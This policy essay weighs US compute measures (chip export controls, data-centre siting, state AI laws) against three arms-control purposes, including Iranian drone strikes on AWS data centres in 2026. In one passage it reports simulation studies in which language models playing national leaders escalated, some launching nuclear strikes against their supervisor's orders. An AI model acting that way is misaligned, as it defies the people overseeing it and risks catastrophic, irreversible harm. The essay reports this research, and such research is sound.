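Suppose two states would each suffer 100 units of loss in a war. If one builds shelters, its losses might fall to 80 while its rival's stay at 100. If it instead acquires the means to destroy the rival's forces early, its own losses might fall to 40 and the rival's rise to 130. An agreement to spare cities might reduce each state's losses to 50. Only the agreement serves a shared interest. Shelters don't directly harm the rival, but the rival may build more weapons to restore its threat. That worry was behind the 1972 limits on missile defence.

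Chip denial would mostly limit losses on only one side. If it weakens Chinese targeting and cyber operations, American and Taiwanese losses should fall. Chinese losses would stay the same or rise, since American forces would keep their own AI.

A defender of denial could answer that a lopsided war ends sooner and so spares both populations. This is plausible for a small conventional war. The argument is much weaker when the losing side has nuclear weapons, because a government facing rapid defeat could use them instead of surrendering.

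### Compute as a means of war

Armies use compute to choose targets, run cyber operations and guide autonomous weapons. Buzatu writes in *Bombing Clouds* that AI-assisted systems reportedly helped American forces identify and prioritise around 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in 2026, or about one every 86 seconds. Better identification could spare civilians whom an army without it might hit by mistake. But careful human checking at that speed requires many people working in parallel, and listing targets faster can also mean more bombing.

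The best public evidence on China's plans for military AI comes from military procurement documents. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) describes a Georgetown University study of thousands of them. The Chinese military asked for drone swarms, software that recognises targets, tools for cyber operations, and systems to help commanders make decisions. It also asked for undersea sensor networks, possibly to track American submarines. Many requests had small budgets and short deadlines, which suggests that the military is running inexpensive tests to see what works. The requests don't show that it already has these systems.

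Bresnick favours tighter chip controls but concedes they would not hold back every military use of AI. Combining data from many sensors and running large language models require advanced chips, but much computer vision does not. A drone that can recognise a tank may need only a modest processor on board. He calls export controls a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon more time.

The controls are also weaker against models that already exist, because training a model takes far more compute than running it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (a number the model learns) for every token (a fragment of a word) in the training text, while running the model takes about two for every token it reads or writes.

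Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text needs about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Eight older data-centre chips, each rated at 300 trillion operations a second and working at a tenth of that speed, would take nearly 1,200 years to train it. The same chips could run the finished model at about 1,200 tokens a second.

An army that already holds a model can use it without buying the latest hardware. DeepSeek's models, which the company trained on American-designed chips, appear repeatedly in the Chinese procurement documents, and no export rule can make them unavailable. Limits on training chips mainly reduce the damage that future models might do.

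Limits on all advanced chips go further, because they restrict how many copies of a model an army can run at once. Chinese chipmakers could not quickly make up the difference. Bresnick reports that Huawei would produce about 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which together would provide less than 1% of the computing capacity its American competitors produce.

The number of copies of an AI program that an army can run probably matters most in cyber operations. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI programs could search for weaknesses continuously and attack many targets at once. Power and water systems are especially exposed because operators may leave known flaws unrepaired for years. An army short of chips would find it harder to attack a hundred utilities at once, but it could still attack a few, and the worst single attack might do just as much harm. Denying chips should therefore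 reduce the number of targets hit more than the damage to any one of them.

AI advice could also make a war more violent, and the amount of compute hardly affects this risk. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national decision-makers in a simulated world, with options ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five escalated at the start, and most produced rare outbursts of violent or nuclear action, although peaceful actions were more common overall. In 2025 Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 newer models, and stronger reasoning did not eliminate the problem. Some of these models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

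Newer models have since replaced these, and a model playing a president in a simulation is very different from a real war cabinet. But a single such adviser needs only a few chips, so a government that wants to keep one away from a nuclear decision has to restrict its use. The same paper cites a proposal to ban autonomous weapons that act independently of people. A ban would serve both sides' interest in controlling escalation, though a rival could change a weapon's software overnight without changing how it looks from outside.

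### Strikes on data centres in the Iran war

Armed forces can also attack compute. On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began their offensive against Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS confirmed the damage at all three, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting such commercial data centres.

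The Bahrain strike is less clearly an attack on a data center than the other two. Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, points out that the drone landed nearby and may have been aimed at something else. Similar ambiguity about intended targets ended restraint in bombing cities in 1940.

Amazon had prepared for accidents rather than war. It divides each region into availability zones, separate groups of data centres with their own power and cooling, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Banks, payment firms and a ride-hailing company reported disruption.

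Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that a second Bahraini zone failed in April, taking the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS said it could not recover data that existed only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them. Backups in another region are a useful way to limit damage because they protect one side's civilians without exposing anyone else's.

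Goldman (2026), in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, counted at least five data centres that Iran or the United States had attacked by early August. They include Amazon's Bahrain site, which Iran hit again on 21 July. Anews' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026), which relies on Iranian media, describes an April strike on a Sharif University data centre in Tehran that supported Iran's national AI platform.

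Iran said it struck Amazon because the company serves American military intelligence. Amazon holds part of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, but there is no public evidence that the damaged buildings did military work. Just Security notes that American rules generally keep military data in the United States or on Pentagon premises. RUSI's analysis considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew what the servers were doing, and suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life.

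The law of war allows an attack on a data centre if the site makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A contract between the owner and an army isn't enough to make the site a lawful target, and under the prevailing view an attacker who is in doubt must treat it as civilian. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) describes the Iranian strikes as likely war crimes, but according to Just Security, the public facts do not support a definitive judgment.

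Lawyers disagree more sharply about buildings that both civilians and armed forces use. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military target, so an attacker need not weigh the loss of the civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross says that the attacker must weigh that loss. The American position favours American forces when they attack, but it would also let an enemy striking an American data centre that held both military systems and hospital records ignore the damage to the hospital's servers.

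Commercial clouds can also widen a war. UNIDIR warns that if an army rents computing power in a neutral country, its enemy might feel compelled to attack there. American policy has added to this danger in the Gulf. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington made hosting and investing in data centres a test of loyalty and then put them to military use. The public record supports the claim about loyalty better than the claim about military use, at least for the sites Iran hit.

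### Moving clusters and separating military work

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes building large AI data centres in remote places, as the superpowers did with many missile silos, and calls this "city avoidance". It argues that the buildings themselves are hard to protect, because above-ground sites cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, and burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

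Building data centres far from where people live would protect residents from explosions, fires and attacks on nearby power plants. Remote sites suit clusters that train models, because nobody is waiting for an instant reply, but work less well for ordinary cloud services, whose users notice delay. Amazon keeps the zones of each region within 100 kilometres of one another to limit that delay.

Remote siting would also have done little to prevent the main civilian harm that reporters documented in the Gulf, the loss of services and data. A bank in Dubai would lose its records even if the destroyed servers were in the desert. Separating military from civilian work is a more promising way to limit that kind of damage.

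Just Security sets out three degrees of separation:

- armed forces can stay out of data centres that serve civilians, as South Korea does by keeping sensitive defence documents in a centre of its own;
- they can buy commercial technology but run it in separate buildings, such as the portable data centres that Amazon makes for the Pentagon;
- where sharing is unavoidable, they can keep their work away from sites that hold critical civilian data such as health or banking records.

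The law already requires states to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from attack, but what counts as feasible is open to argument. Israel maintains that commercial clouds give it capabilities that state-owned data centres could not provide, and UNIDIR believes that only commercial providers can currently manage computing on the scale modern forces want. States are also tempted to mix military and civilian computing, for the bad reason that a purely military site loses whatever protection its civilian neighbours gave it.

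Separation also has to be visible to the enemy, because an attacker who cannot tell a civilian site from a military one may strike both. The difference is hard to see because cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers and can move work between countries with little disruption. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that inspections could help rivals spare data centres that only run consumer services. In principle, each government could declare certain sites free of military work and promise not to attack the other's declared sites. This rule would be simple, and each side would have a reason to keep it as long as the other did. However, each side would need a way to check the declarations, or an army could hide its most valuable systems at sites its enemy had promised to spare.

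### Whether a milder war is easier to start

Limiting the damage from war could make war more likely, because leaders may be more willing to start a war they expect to be mild. A measure that saves lives in each war could therefore increase total deaths.

The earlier formula for expected loss, *p* × *D* + *C*, shows how much the chance of war can rise before it cancels the benefit of a measure that limits damage. If the cost of preparation is ignored, a measure that cuts the damage by a fifth still lowers expected losses unless the chance of war rises by a quarter or more. If the measure cuts the damage by nine tenths, the chance of war would have to rise tenfold to cancel the benefit.

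The chance of an attack rises more if leaders are already close to launching one. For example, a government that would gain 10 from a successful nuclear war and lose 1,000 would still have no reason to attack if the damage were halved to 500. But if a small strike would gain it 10 and lose it 12 through retaliation, remote siting could make the strike attractive by reducing civilian harm and so softening the retaliation to 9. The objection is therefore stronger for a raid on an isolated data centre than for an all-out war.

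Separating civilian from military work may prevent a good deal of damage without weakening deterrence much, because an attacker is deterred mainly by what it expects to suffer itself. Losses among bystanders add little to that, and the prospect of a Bahraini hospital losing its records would probably not have made Tehran more cautious. The Gulf strikes cannot settle whether separation weakens deterrence, because the war had already begun when Iran chose its targets.

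A government confident that it can use a direct line between leaders to stop a war may take more risks at the start. But the line also helps in a war that began by mistake, which no amount of expected damage would have deterred.

### What the US measures would do in a war

The judgments below are inferences based on the assumption that companies and governments enforce the rules reasonably well. A measure counts as serving the second purpose only if it would reduce losses on both sides.

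The existing controls on chips, memory and tools do not meet that standard. They probably reduce American and Taiwanese losses somewhat by limiting how much AI the Chinese military can run, and the benefit would be larger in a long war. They do little about small drones or models that China already has, and they do not protect Chinese civilians.

The H200 rule slightly weakens this protection, because the chip has plenty of memory and is well suited to running existing models. A Chinese company could buy it for commercial work and later use it to serve the armed forces. The effect is negligible for now because Nvidia is no longer shipping the chip.

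The remote-access rule is the only federal chip measure that could plausibly benefit both sides, though officials do not claim that it does. If large Chinese workloads stay out of Malaysia or Indonesia, American forces have less reason to attack targets there, and the war is less likely to spread. But clusters below the rule's limit can still run many copies of a model. The rule also lets American companies build in the same countries, so China might still find targets there.

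The AI Overwatch Act would extend the one-sided protection of the existing controls to a wider set of chips and rentals. The Match Act could have the largest such effect, but only after several years, as Chinese factories fell behind and worn-out tools became harder to replace. Neither bill would require the American military to limit anything.

The Chip Security Act would not reduce damage directly. Its location records could one day help governments declare where clusters are, but a spy could also steal them to pick targets. The largest sites are easy to see from space, so theft would probably add little danger.

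California's and New York's laws would have little effect in wartime. The safety plans they require may make models harder for criminals or terrorists to misuse, but the laws do not limit how armed forces use AI or require companies to keep military work separate from civilian services.

The White House accord's controls to stop models from breaking into unintended systems might also keep an AI cyber operation from spreading to hospitals or neutral countries, if companies keep those controls in place for military customers. But the accord does not require separate data centres, and Amazon, whose buildings Iran struck, has not signed it.

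## Whether compute measures lower the cost of preparing for war

The third purpose of arms control is to reduce the money and goodwill that both rivals lose by preparing for a war, even if it never comes. Jervis saw much merit in Brodie's view that arms control should concentrate on saving money, but added that arms control may have helped produce the low risk of war that Brodie took for granted.

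### The arithmetic of an arms race

Suppose the United States puts 10 units of effort into military AI and China puts in 1. If both double their effort, the ratio stays at 10 to 1, but their combined effort rises from 11 units to 22. Each government still has a reason to double, because the American advantage would fall to 5 to 1 if only China did so and rise to 20 to 1 if only the United States did. An agreement not to double would keep the ratio at 10 to 1 and save the United States 10 units and China 1.

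The saving is this clear only if the ratio is what matters. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China does not need parity, only enough chips in one place for a single Chinese laboratory to match the American leaders. If training a leading model takes 1.5 units, going from 1 unit to 2 would let China train one. But the race also raises the amount of compute a leading model needs. The largest American training clusters had about 100,000 chips when CSIS wrote, and it expected a single leading model to need millions by 2030. China may then need its second unit just to keep the position its first unit used to give it.

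Data centres also differ from missiles because they can pay for themselves by doing civilian work, while a missile in its silo earns nothing. Anyone estimating the cost of an AI arms race therefore has to decide first which computers to count.

### Which spending counts as preparation

A workable test is whether the state or firm would buy the same thing if the rival state did not exist. The cost of preparation is then what the buyer spends beyond what it would have spent anyway.

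The rival has to be a state because companies are also competing with each other. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson 2026), by a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes one AI race among a handful of companies and another between the United States and China. When Google builds a data centre to keep up with Microsoft, that is business competition, even if an army could later use the building.

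Simpler tests are less accurate. Counting everything an army could use would classify the whole cloud industry as war preparation, while counting only what defence ministries buy would miss a chip factory that a government subsidises because it fears a blockade. The proposed test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what would be spent without the rival. Analysts have to infer it from who pays, what the customers want, and whether the spending began before the rivalry.

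American data centres are by far the largest item. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) puts the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned for 2026 at $720–740 billion, which includes things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

Most of this spending looks commercial. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026) reports that Google's quarterly cloud revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion and the division's operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about 11% of its market value in after-hours trading when it reported lower profits than analysts expected and a $9.1 billion cash outflow after investment. That reaction suggests shareholders judge the spending by its financial return rather than its value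 to national defence.

Rivalry with China probably explains a small part of the four companies' spending. In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress to speed up permits for AI infrastructure and described the national strategy as one of global AI dominance. Cheaper and faster permits lead to some extra building. If rivalry accounted for only 2% of the companies' spending, that would still be about $15 billion, more than the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026.

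The new data centres would also become preparation under this test if revenue fell short and Washington paid to keep construction going to stay ahead of China. Ferguson calculates that $9 trillion of investment over five years, the top of the range he considers, would need about $2.7 trillion in annual revenue to earn a 10% return. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that five companies had already issued $218 billion in bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could invest up to $1.16 trillion in 2027.

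Defence budgets are easier to classify, though not all of the spending is a response to China. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 covers the Pentagon's administrative work as well as combat, and any large employer might buy office software. American forces have also used AI against Iran, so some of the $13.4 billion request would remain even if China were friendly. Most of that request was for drones and other vehicles rather than compute. China publishes no comparable figure.

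Chinese chip subsidies are mixed evidence on whether American export controls have raised China's spending. Beijing's national chip investment fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (roughly $47 billion) in 2024. The first round came eight years before the controls of October 2022, so China already wanted its own chip industry. The increase from the second round to the third, about 140 billion yuan or $19 billion, is a crude estimate of how much the controls added to the fund. It includes some growth that would have happened without the controls, but it leaves out spending by local governments, state banks and companies such as Huawei.

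The U.S. CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for chip factories. Congress passed it largely out of concern about China and American dependence on Taiwanese chips. Much of that money therefore counts as preparation for war, even though the factories also make chips for cars and phones.

### What denial adds

The clearest extra cost is duplicated work. CSIS describes a Huawei plan to replace American components throughout the chip supply chain, including the software that turns a circuit design into instructions for a factory. Chinese engineers have to write much of that software almost from scratch. Huawei is also reportedly pursuing two ways of producing extreme ultraviolet light, which chipmakers use to print the finest features. One fires lasers at droplets of tin, as ASML's machines do, and the other uses beams of electrons. ASML says its machines took 17 years and more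 than €6 billion to develop. Developing a Chinese copy would mean repeating much of that effort.

Retaliation can lead Western countries to duplicate supplies too. After China restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review essay highly critical of the American controls, predicted production stoppages at carmakers, followed by years of spending on new Western mineral supplies.

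Lost American sales are harder to estimate. The Cairo Review says the disruption cost chip and toolmaking companies hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not show how it reached that figure. Nvidia's accounts give a smaller but firmer figure, a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use because of the short-lived restriction on the H20 in 2025.

Nvidia can probably sell elsewhere most of what it would have sold in China, since it is already rushing to secure parts. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that data-centre revenue rose 110% in a year to $107.6 billion, and that the company's forecast for the next quarter assumes no Chinese data-centre compute revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia had committed $390 billion to future supplies and capacity, up from $279 billion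 three months earlier, mainly because of long-term contracts for memory.

Jensen Huang, who had a strong interest in a high number, valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion for 2025. At Nvidia's recent gross margin of about 75%, losing all of it would cost the company about $37 billion a year in gross profit. If every chip found another buyer at the same price, the loss would be close to zero. The loss is probably nearer the low end for now, but it will rise if supply catches up with demand.

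In the longer term, American companies could lose the market for good. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that strict controls exclude American suppliers from the top of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips take their place. The essay also claims that AI progress had reached a plateau, which was a poor assumption. Within months, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found a security flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But the argument about market share does not depend on a plateau, because customers who have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips may not come back.

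Enforcement is cheap by comparison, at least for the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2025 for all its work, which the four big cloud companies now spend about every two hours. Exporters and data centre operators pay more in legal fees, record-keeping and delays, but nobody seems to have totalled these costs. Smuggling also wastes the effort that smugglers put into hiding chips and officials put into looking for them. The mark-up that a Chinese buyer pays is not a real loss, because it is income for the smuggler. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

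Strain with allies falls on the political side of the 1961 formula and can't be measured in money. The Cairo Review describes Japan and the Netherlands as unwilling participants that have kept resisting parts of the American system. CoCom had the same trouble, though its members had at least agreed on the lists of controlled goods.

A reasonable guess is that denial costs the United States and China, excluding their allies, tens of billions of dollars a year combined, mainly in duplicated industry and lost sales. That is a lot for a policy, but it is small compared with what American companies spend on data centres for their own reasons.

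### Whether China's costs are America's gains

Money that Beijing spends on copying ASML's machines cannot go to missiles, so supporters of denial may count some of China's costs as an American benefit. Schelling (1967), in *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, examined this reasoning and found that it holds only when the two sides' interests are strictly opposed. Otherwise, a rival's extra costs do not show whether the side imposing them has gained, or by how much.

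His example was a rival that plans to buy 100 missiles at $1 each and expects half of them to survive an attack. The United States then invents a device that would destroy three quarters of them. To keep 50 survivors, the rival could buy 200 of the same missiles for $200, or 50 invulnerable ones at $2.20 each for $110. It chooses the invulnerable ones, so it spends only $10 more than planned but can launch 50 missiles in a surprise attack instead of 100. That reduction is worth far more than $10 to the Americans.

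If the rival could also buy a cheaper missile for 53 cents, of which a quarter would survive, 200 of these would cost $106. The rival would therefore choose them, and could launch all 200 in a surprise attack. The Americans would have imposed almost the same cost as before but would be much worse off. If the cheaper missile had cost 57 cents, the rival would have bought the invulnerable ones.

Chip controls leave China with a similar choice. A company can make do with older chips and more electricity, or it can invest in Chinese chipmaking tools. The two may cost about the same, but the first keeps the company dependent on foreign suppliers, while the second helps create an industry that Washington cannot cut off. American officials therefore cannot tell from the size of China's chip subsidies whether the controls are working.

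Imposing costs sometimes weakens an enemy. Schelling cites a study by Burton Klein, who found that at the height of the Allied bombing Germany was putting up to a third of its military production into air defence. Those guns and aircraft would otherwise have gone to the front. It is less clear that China's chip subsidies come out of its military budget. If they come out of spending on roads, schools or other industries instead, the United States gets no direct military benefit. Even if the strategy succeeds, it fails the third purpose, because it works by making preparation for war more expensive for one of the two rivals.

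### Whether a lead lets the leader relax

The best economic argument for denial is that a state with a secure lead can spend less or move more slowly. A country 18 months ahead could take six months to test a dangerous system and still be a year in front. With a lead of only three months, it would fall behind its rival during the same tests. In a May 2026 statement quoted by Ferguson, Anthropic urged Washington to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, partly by restricting China's access to compute.

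The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) disputed the common picture of a Cold War arms race between the superpowers. American spending on strategic forces had been falling since the early 1960s, when the United States was far ahead, while Soviet forces grew. A country in the lead can evidently cut its spending, but the American lead then shrank, and many in Washington concluded that the cuts had been a mistake.

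So far the American lead in AI has not brought spending down. CSIS projected that the United States would have about 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 to China's 4.6 million, and most of the American chips were better. The four companies still raised their combined spending plans for 2026 from around $640 billion in January to more than $720 billion by October. They might have spent more if China had been closer behind, but nothing in their behaviour suggests that they felt able to spend less.

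The US lead over China has not made the government more patient either. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an executive order on voluntary reviews of new AI models, saying that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". In June he signed a weaker order, which asks some companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release. That voluntary delay is far shorter than the lead would allow, but under Sullivan's doctrine no lead would be large enough for the United States to relax.

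A more basic reason to doubt the argument is that the country holds the lead over China, but the decision to slow down rests mostly with companies whose closest competitors are also American. Anthropic gains no time over OpenAI when a Chinese laboratory runs short of chips. A company can, however, use its own lead. Instead of releasing Mythos Preview to everyone, Anthropic gave it to more than 50 large organisations so that they could repair their software. Ferguson reads this as a display of power aimed at Anthropic's competitors, but whatever the motive, it gave defenders some time. Anthropic expected others to match the model within six to 18 months.

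### Safety testing under pressure

A race may also have a cost that appears in nobody's budget, if developers skip tests to save time. Suppose three months of testing would cut the chance of a serious failure from 4% to 1%, and a failure would cost the developer 100 units and everyone else 900. Testing is then worth 3 units to the developer and 30 to society, including the developer. If the delay costs the developer 1 unit in lost sales, it runs the tests. If the delay also means losing first place to a competitor, at a total cost of 5 units, it skips them. If every competitor has to wait the same three months, nobody loses first place and the developer runs the tests.

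Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2017 that an AI race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". The Cairo Review quotes him to show that he has since come to support winning that race. The two positions are consistent if he believes the race is happening anyway and the more careful side should win it. Public spending on safety is small. Ferguson puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that works on testing AI models, at $10 million, and notes that a senior researcher at a top laboratory can earn more.

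Denying chips to Chinese developers may relieve pressure on American developers, if those are the competitors they worry about. But it may also make Chinese developers less careful, because a laboratory that is short of chips has to choose between training its next model and testing its last one. Schelling addressed this kind of problem in his essay on costs, where he noted that a state can want its enemy to have certain things, such as equipment that prevents false alarms, and should be careful not to make them so expensive that the enemy does without. It is unknown whether Chinese laboratories have cut back on testing for lack of chips.

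The Cairo Review argues that American policy prevents any international regime for AI safety. Beijing agreed to the September 2026 incident channel while the chip controls were still in force, which is evidence against a claim that broad. The controls may still make deeper cooperation harder.

Counting weaker testing as a cost of preparing for war stretches the 1961 meaning, although Schelling's phrase "costs and risks" leaves some room for it. An army that fields an untested targeting system because it fears China is taking a risk of preparation, much as an air force did when it kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air. A company that rushes out a shopping assistant to beat a competitor is not preparing for war. As with spending, a shortcut counts if the developer would have run the missing tests had there been no rival state. An accident that might start a war belongs under the first purpose,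 and including it here too would count the benefit of preventing it twice.

### Which US measures save money

These verdicts are again inferences, since no published study seems to have judged the measures by what they add to both countries' costs.

The existing controls on chips, memory and chipmaking tools make preparing for war more expensive for both the United States and China. They lead China to rebuild an industry that already exists elsewhere, while American companies lose some sales and Washington loses some goodwill among its allies. A secure lead could in theory bring savings, but none have appeared.

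The H200 rule is the only federal chip measure whose design could save both countries money. A Chinese company that can buy a good American chip has less need for an expensive Chinese substitute, and the American seller earns revenue. The rule's testing requirement and tariff reduce these gains. Beijing's preference for domestic chips reduces them more, because it keeps China's duplicate chip industry growing regardless of what the United States sells. Nvidia is no longer shipping the chips, so the rule currently saves neither country money.

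The remote-access rule raises costs. Renting was the cheapest way for a Chinese company to use advanced chips without anyone building a second supply chain, and the rule removes that option for large customers. It also requires data centre operators around the world to check their tenants and gives governments in Southeast Asia a new grievance.

The AI Overwatch Act would raise costs further, especially if its ban were permanent. Chinese buyers who expect American chips to return have some reason to put off switching to Huawei, and a permanent ban would remove that reason.

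The Match Act would probably be the most expensive measure. It would give China the strongest motive to develop its own tools and put pressure on the Dutch and Japanese governments over companies they value highly. Beijing has made each round of its chip fund larger than the last, which suggests that it will pay a great deal for independence, although in theory a control can be so effective that the rival gives up and saves its money.

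The Chip Security Act could raise or lower costs. Location checks would add to the price of exported chips and might make foreign customers uneasy about American hardware. They could also make smuggling less profitable and inspections cheaper. The largest saving would come if Washington trusted the checks enough to drop its special licences for countries such as Malaysia, but the bill does not require it to do so.

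California's and New York's laws do little to lower the cost of preparing for war in the 1961 sense. If weaker testing counts as a cost, they help a little, because they impose similar duties on all large developers within their reach, and a company loses less ground by being careful when its competitors have to be careful too. The White House accord could have the same effect among its six signatories, but it is voluntary. Neither the accord nor the state laws can reassure an American company that fears being overtaken by a Chinese one.

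## When the three purposes conflict

A measure that serves one of the three purposes can work against another. An analyst can compare the gain with the loss for one country using the expected-loss formula, *p* × *D* + *C*, if the chance of war (*p*) and the cost of preparation (*C*) are both yearly figures.

Suppose the annual chance of war, *p*, is 1% and the damage from a war, *D*, is $20 trillion. (These figures and those in the later examples are invented.) Expected war losses are then $200 billion a year. The government adopts a measure that cuts the damage by 10%, to $18 trillion, but alarms its rival enough to raise the chance of war to 1.2%. Expected losses rise to $216 billion a year, even though a war would be milder. They would have stayed at $200 billion if the measure had raised *p* to only about 1.11%.

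If the measure also costs $5 billion a year, *p* can rise only to about 1.08% before the country is worse off. On these figures, a tenth of a percentage point of *p* is worth $20 billion a year. An export control that cost the country $20 billion a year would therefore break even if it lowered the chance of war from 1% to 0.9%. If it instead raised the chance to 1.1%, the total loss would be $40 billion a year, and nobody could detect a change that small in either direction.

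### How the terms affect one another

The formula is an ordinary expected-value calculation. Nobody seems to have published it as a statement of the 1961 purposes, but several writers have modelled the links between its terms.

Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, modeled a missile war between two nuclear states and found that an arms race could lead to war or to peace, depending on how many weapons each side had at the start and at the end. The same was true of a race to disarm, so a cut in *C* can raise *p*.

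One reason, which Schelling had explained in *The Strategy of Conflict*, is that an attacker needs more weapons per target when the defender has more weapons. Suppose each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target, and an attacker feels safe if about five enemy missiles survive. It needs 120 missiles to attack 40, or three per target, but only 10 to attack 10. If two rivals both cut their forces from 40 missiles to 10, each therefore gains the ability to disarm the other, which neither had before.

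The worry that a milder war is easier to start also has some formal support. *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* models wars in which outsiders may intervene. In the model, interventions that make war less destructive across the board also make conflict more likely, and raising the cost of arms makes destructive wars more likely. The second result counts against chip denial, which raises a rival's cost of arming, but a model of outside intervention may not apply to two great powers facing each other directly.

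The trade-off between *p* and *D* is closest to what the economist McGuire (1967) studied in *The Structure of Choice Between Deterrence and Defense*. He asked how two superpowers should divide fixed budgets between weapons that inflict damage and defences that limit it. Each side's choice changes the damage to both, so two governments choosing separately can reach an outcome that both like less than one they could have agreed on.

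### What the expression leaves out

Anyone using the expression has to guess at *p*. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) describes both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war as highly uncertain. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* suggests that some analysts publish estimates to push policymakers to act, and that estimates may differ only because analysts have different scenarios in mind.

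Not knowing *p* matters less when a measure changes only *p* and *D*, because the same proportional rise in *p* cancels the benefit whatever *p* was at the start. It matters more when the measure also costs money. Taking $2 trillion off the damage reduces the expected damage by $20 billion a year if *p* is 1%, but by only $2 billion if *p* is 0.1%. If the measure costs $5 billion a year and doesn't change *p*, it is worth having only when *p* is above 0.25%.

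A measure's effect on *p* is just as hard to estimate. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* points out that analysts of nuclear stability usually take political and psychological causes of war as given. They can work out how a new weapon changes the incentive to strike first, but they can say little about how it changes what two leaders think of each other. Estimates of *D* are also rough. McGuire thought the same forces on both sides could produce war outcomes that differed by a factor of two or three, which would obscure a 10% improvement.

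The same measure can also lower one country's expected war losses and raise another's. Suppose it cuts the first country's damage from $20 trillion to $18 trillion, raises its rival's to $21 trillion, and raises *p* from 1% to 1.05%. Expected losses fall to $189 billion for the first country and rise to about $220 billion for the rival. Adding the two figures would hide why the rival objects.

Leaders and citizens may disagree as well. In a comment printed with McGuire's paper, the economist Robert Eisner recalled that Kennedy reportedly put the odds that the Soviets would go all the way to war over Cuba at between one in three and even. Eisner asked whether removing the missiles had been worth such a risk to ordinary Americans, or only to a president a few weeks away from congressional elections. Leaving the missiles in Cuba also carried some risk, so Kennedy was choosing between two risks.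 But the expression does not determine whose losses *D* should measure.

The most serious omission is everything a state wants besides avoiding war. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites a history of the Cuban crisis by James Blight and David Welch, who found that Kennedy's hawkish advisers favoured whatever was most likely to get the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster. The doves wanted the lowest risk of nuclear war, even if the missiles were then more likely to stay. The expression includes only the doves' concern, so taken literally it implies that a state should surrender whenever surrender would do little harm by that measure.

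The remedy is to compare the value of what a policy protects with the policy's expected loss. If abandoning an ally would lower *p* from 1% to 0.5%, it would save $100 billion a year in expected losses. A government that believes those figures and still refuses must value the alliance at more than $100 billion a year. That position is coherent, and American support for Taiwan may be an example.

### The ABM Treaty

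In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted more damage in a possible war in exchange for a lower chance of having one. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty banned nationwide systems meant to limit damage by shooting down incoming warheads. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) explains that this left both countries open to devastating retaliation if either attacked. A companion agreement froze the numbers of long-range missile launchers at rough parity, which made a disarming first strike very difficult.

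Five years earlier, experts had disagreed about whether such a bargain made sense. McGuire expected missile defences to improve and argued that they could substitute for limits on missiles. If a war might kill 150 million people on each side, he thought both sides would gain by reducing the number they could kill by equal amounts, until only 10 to 50 million were at risk, which would still be enough to deter. A complete freeze on missile defence might therefore suit neither side.

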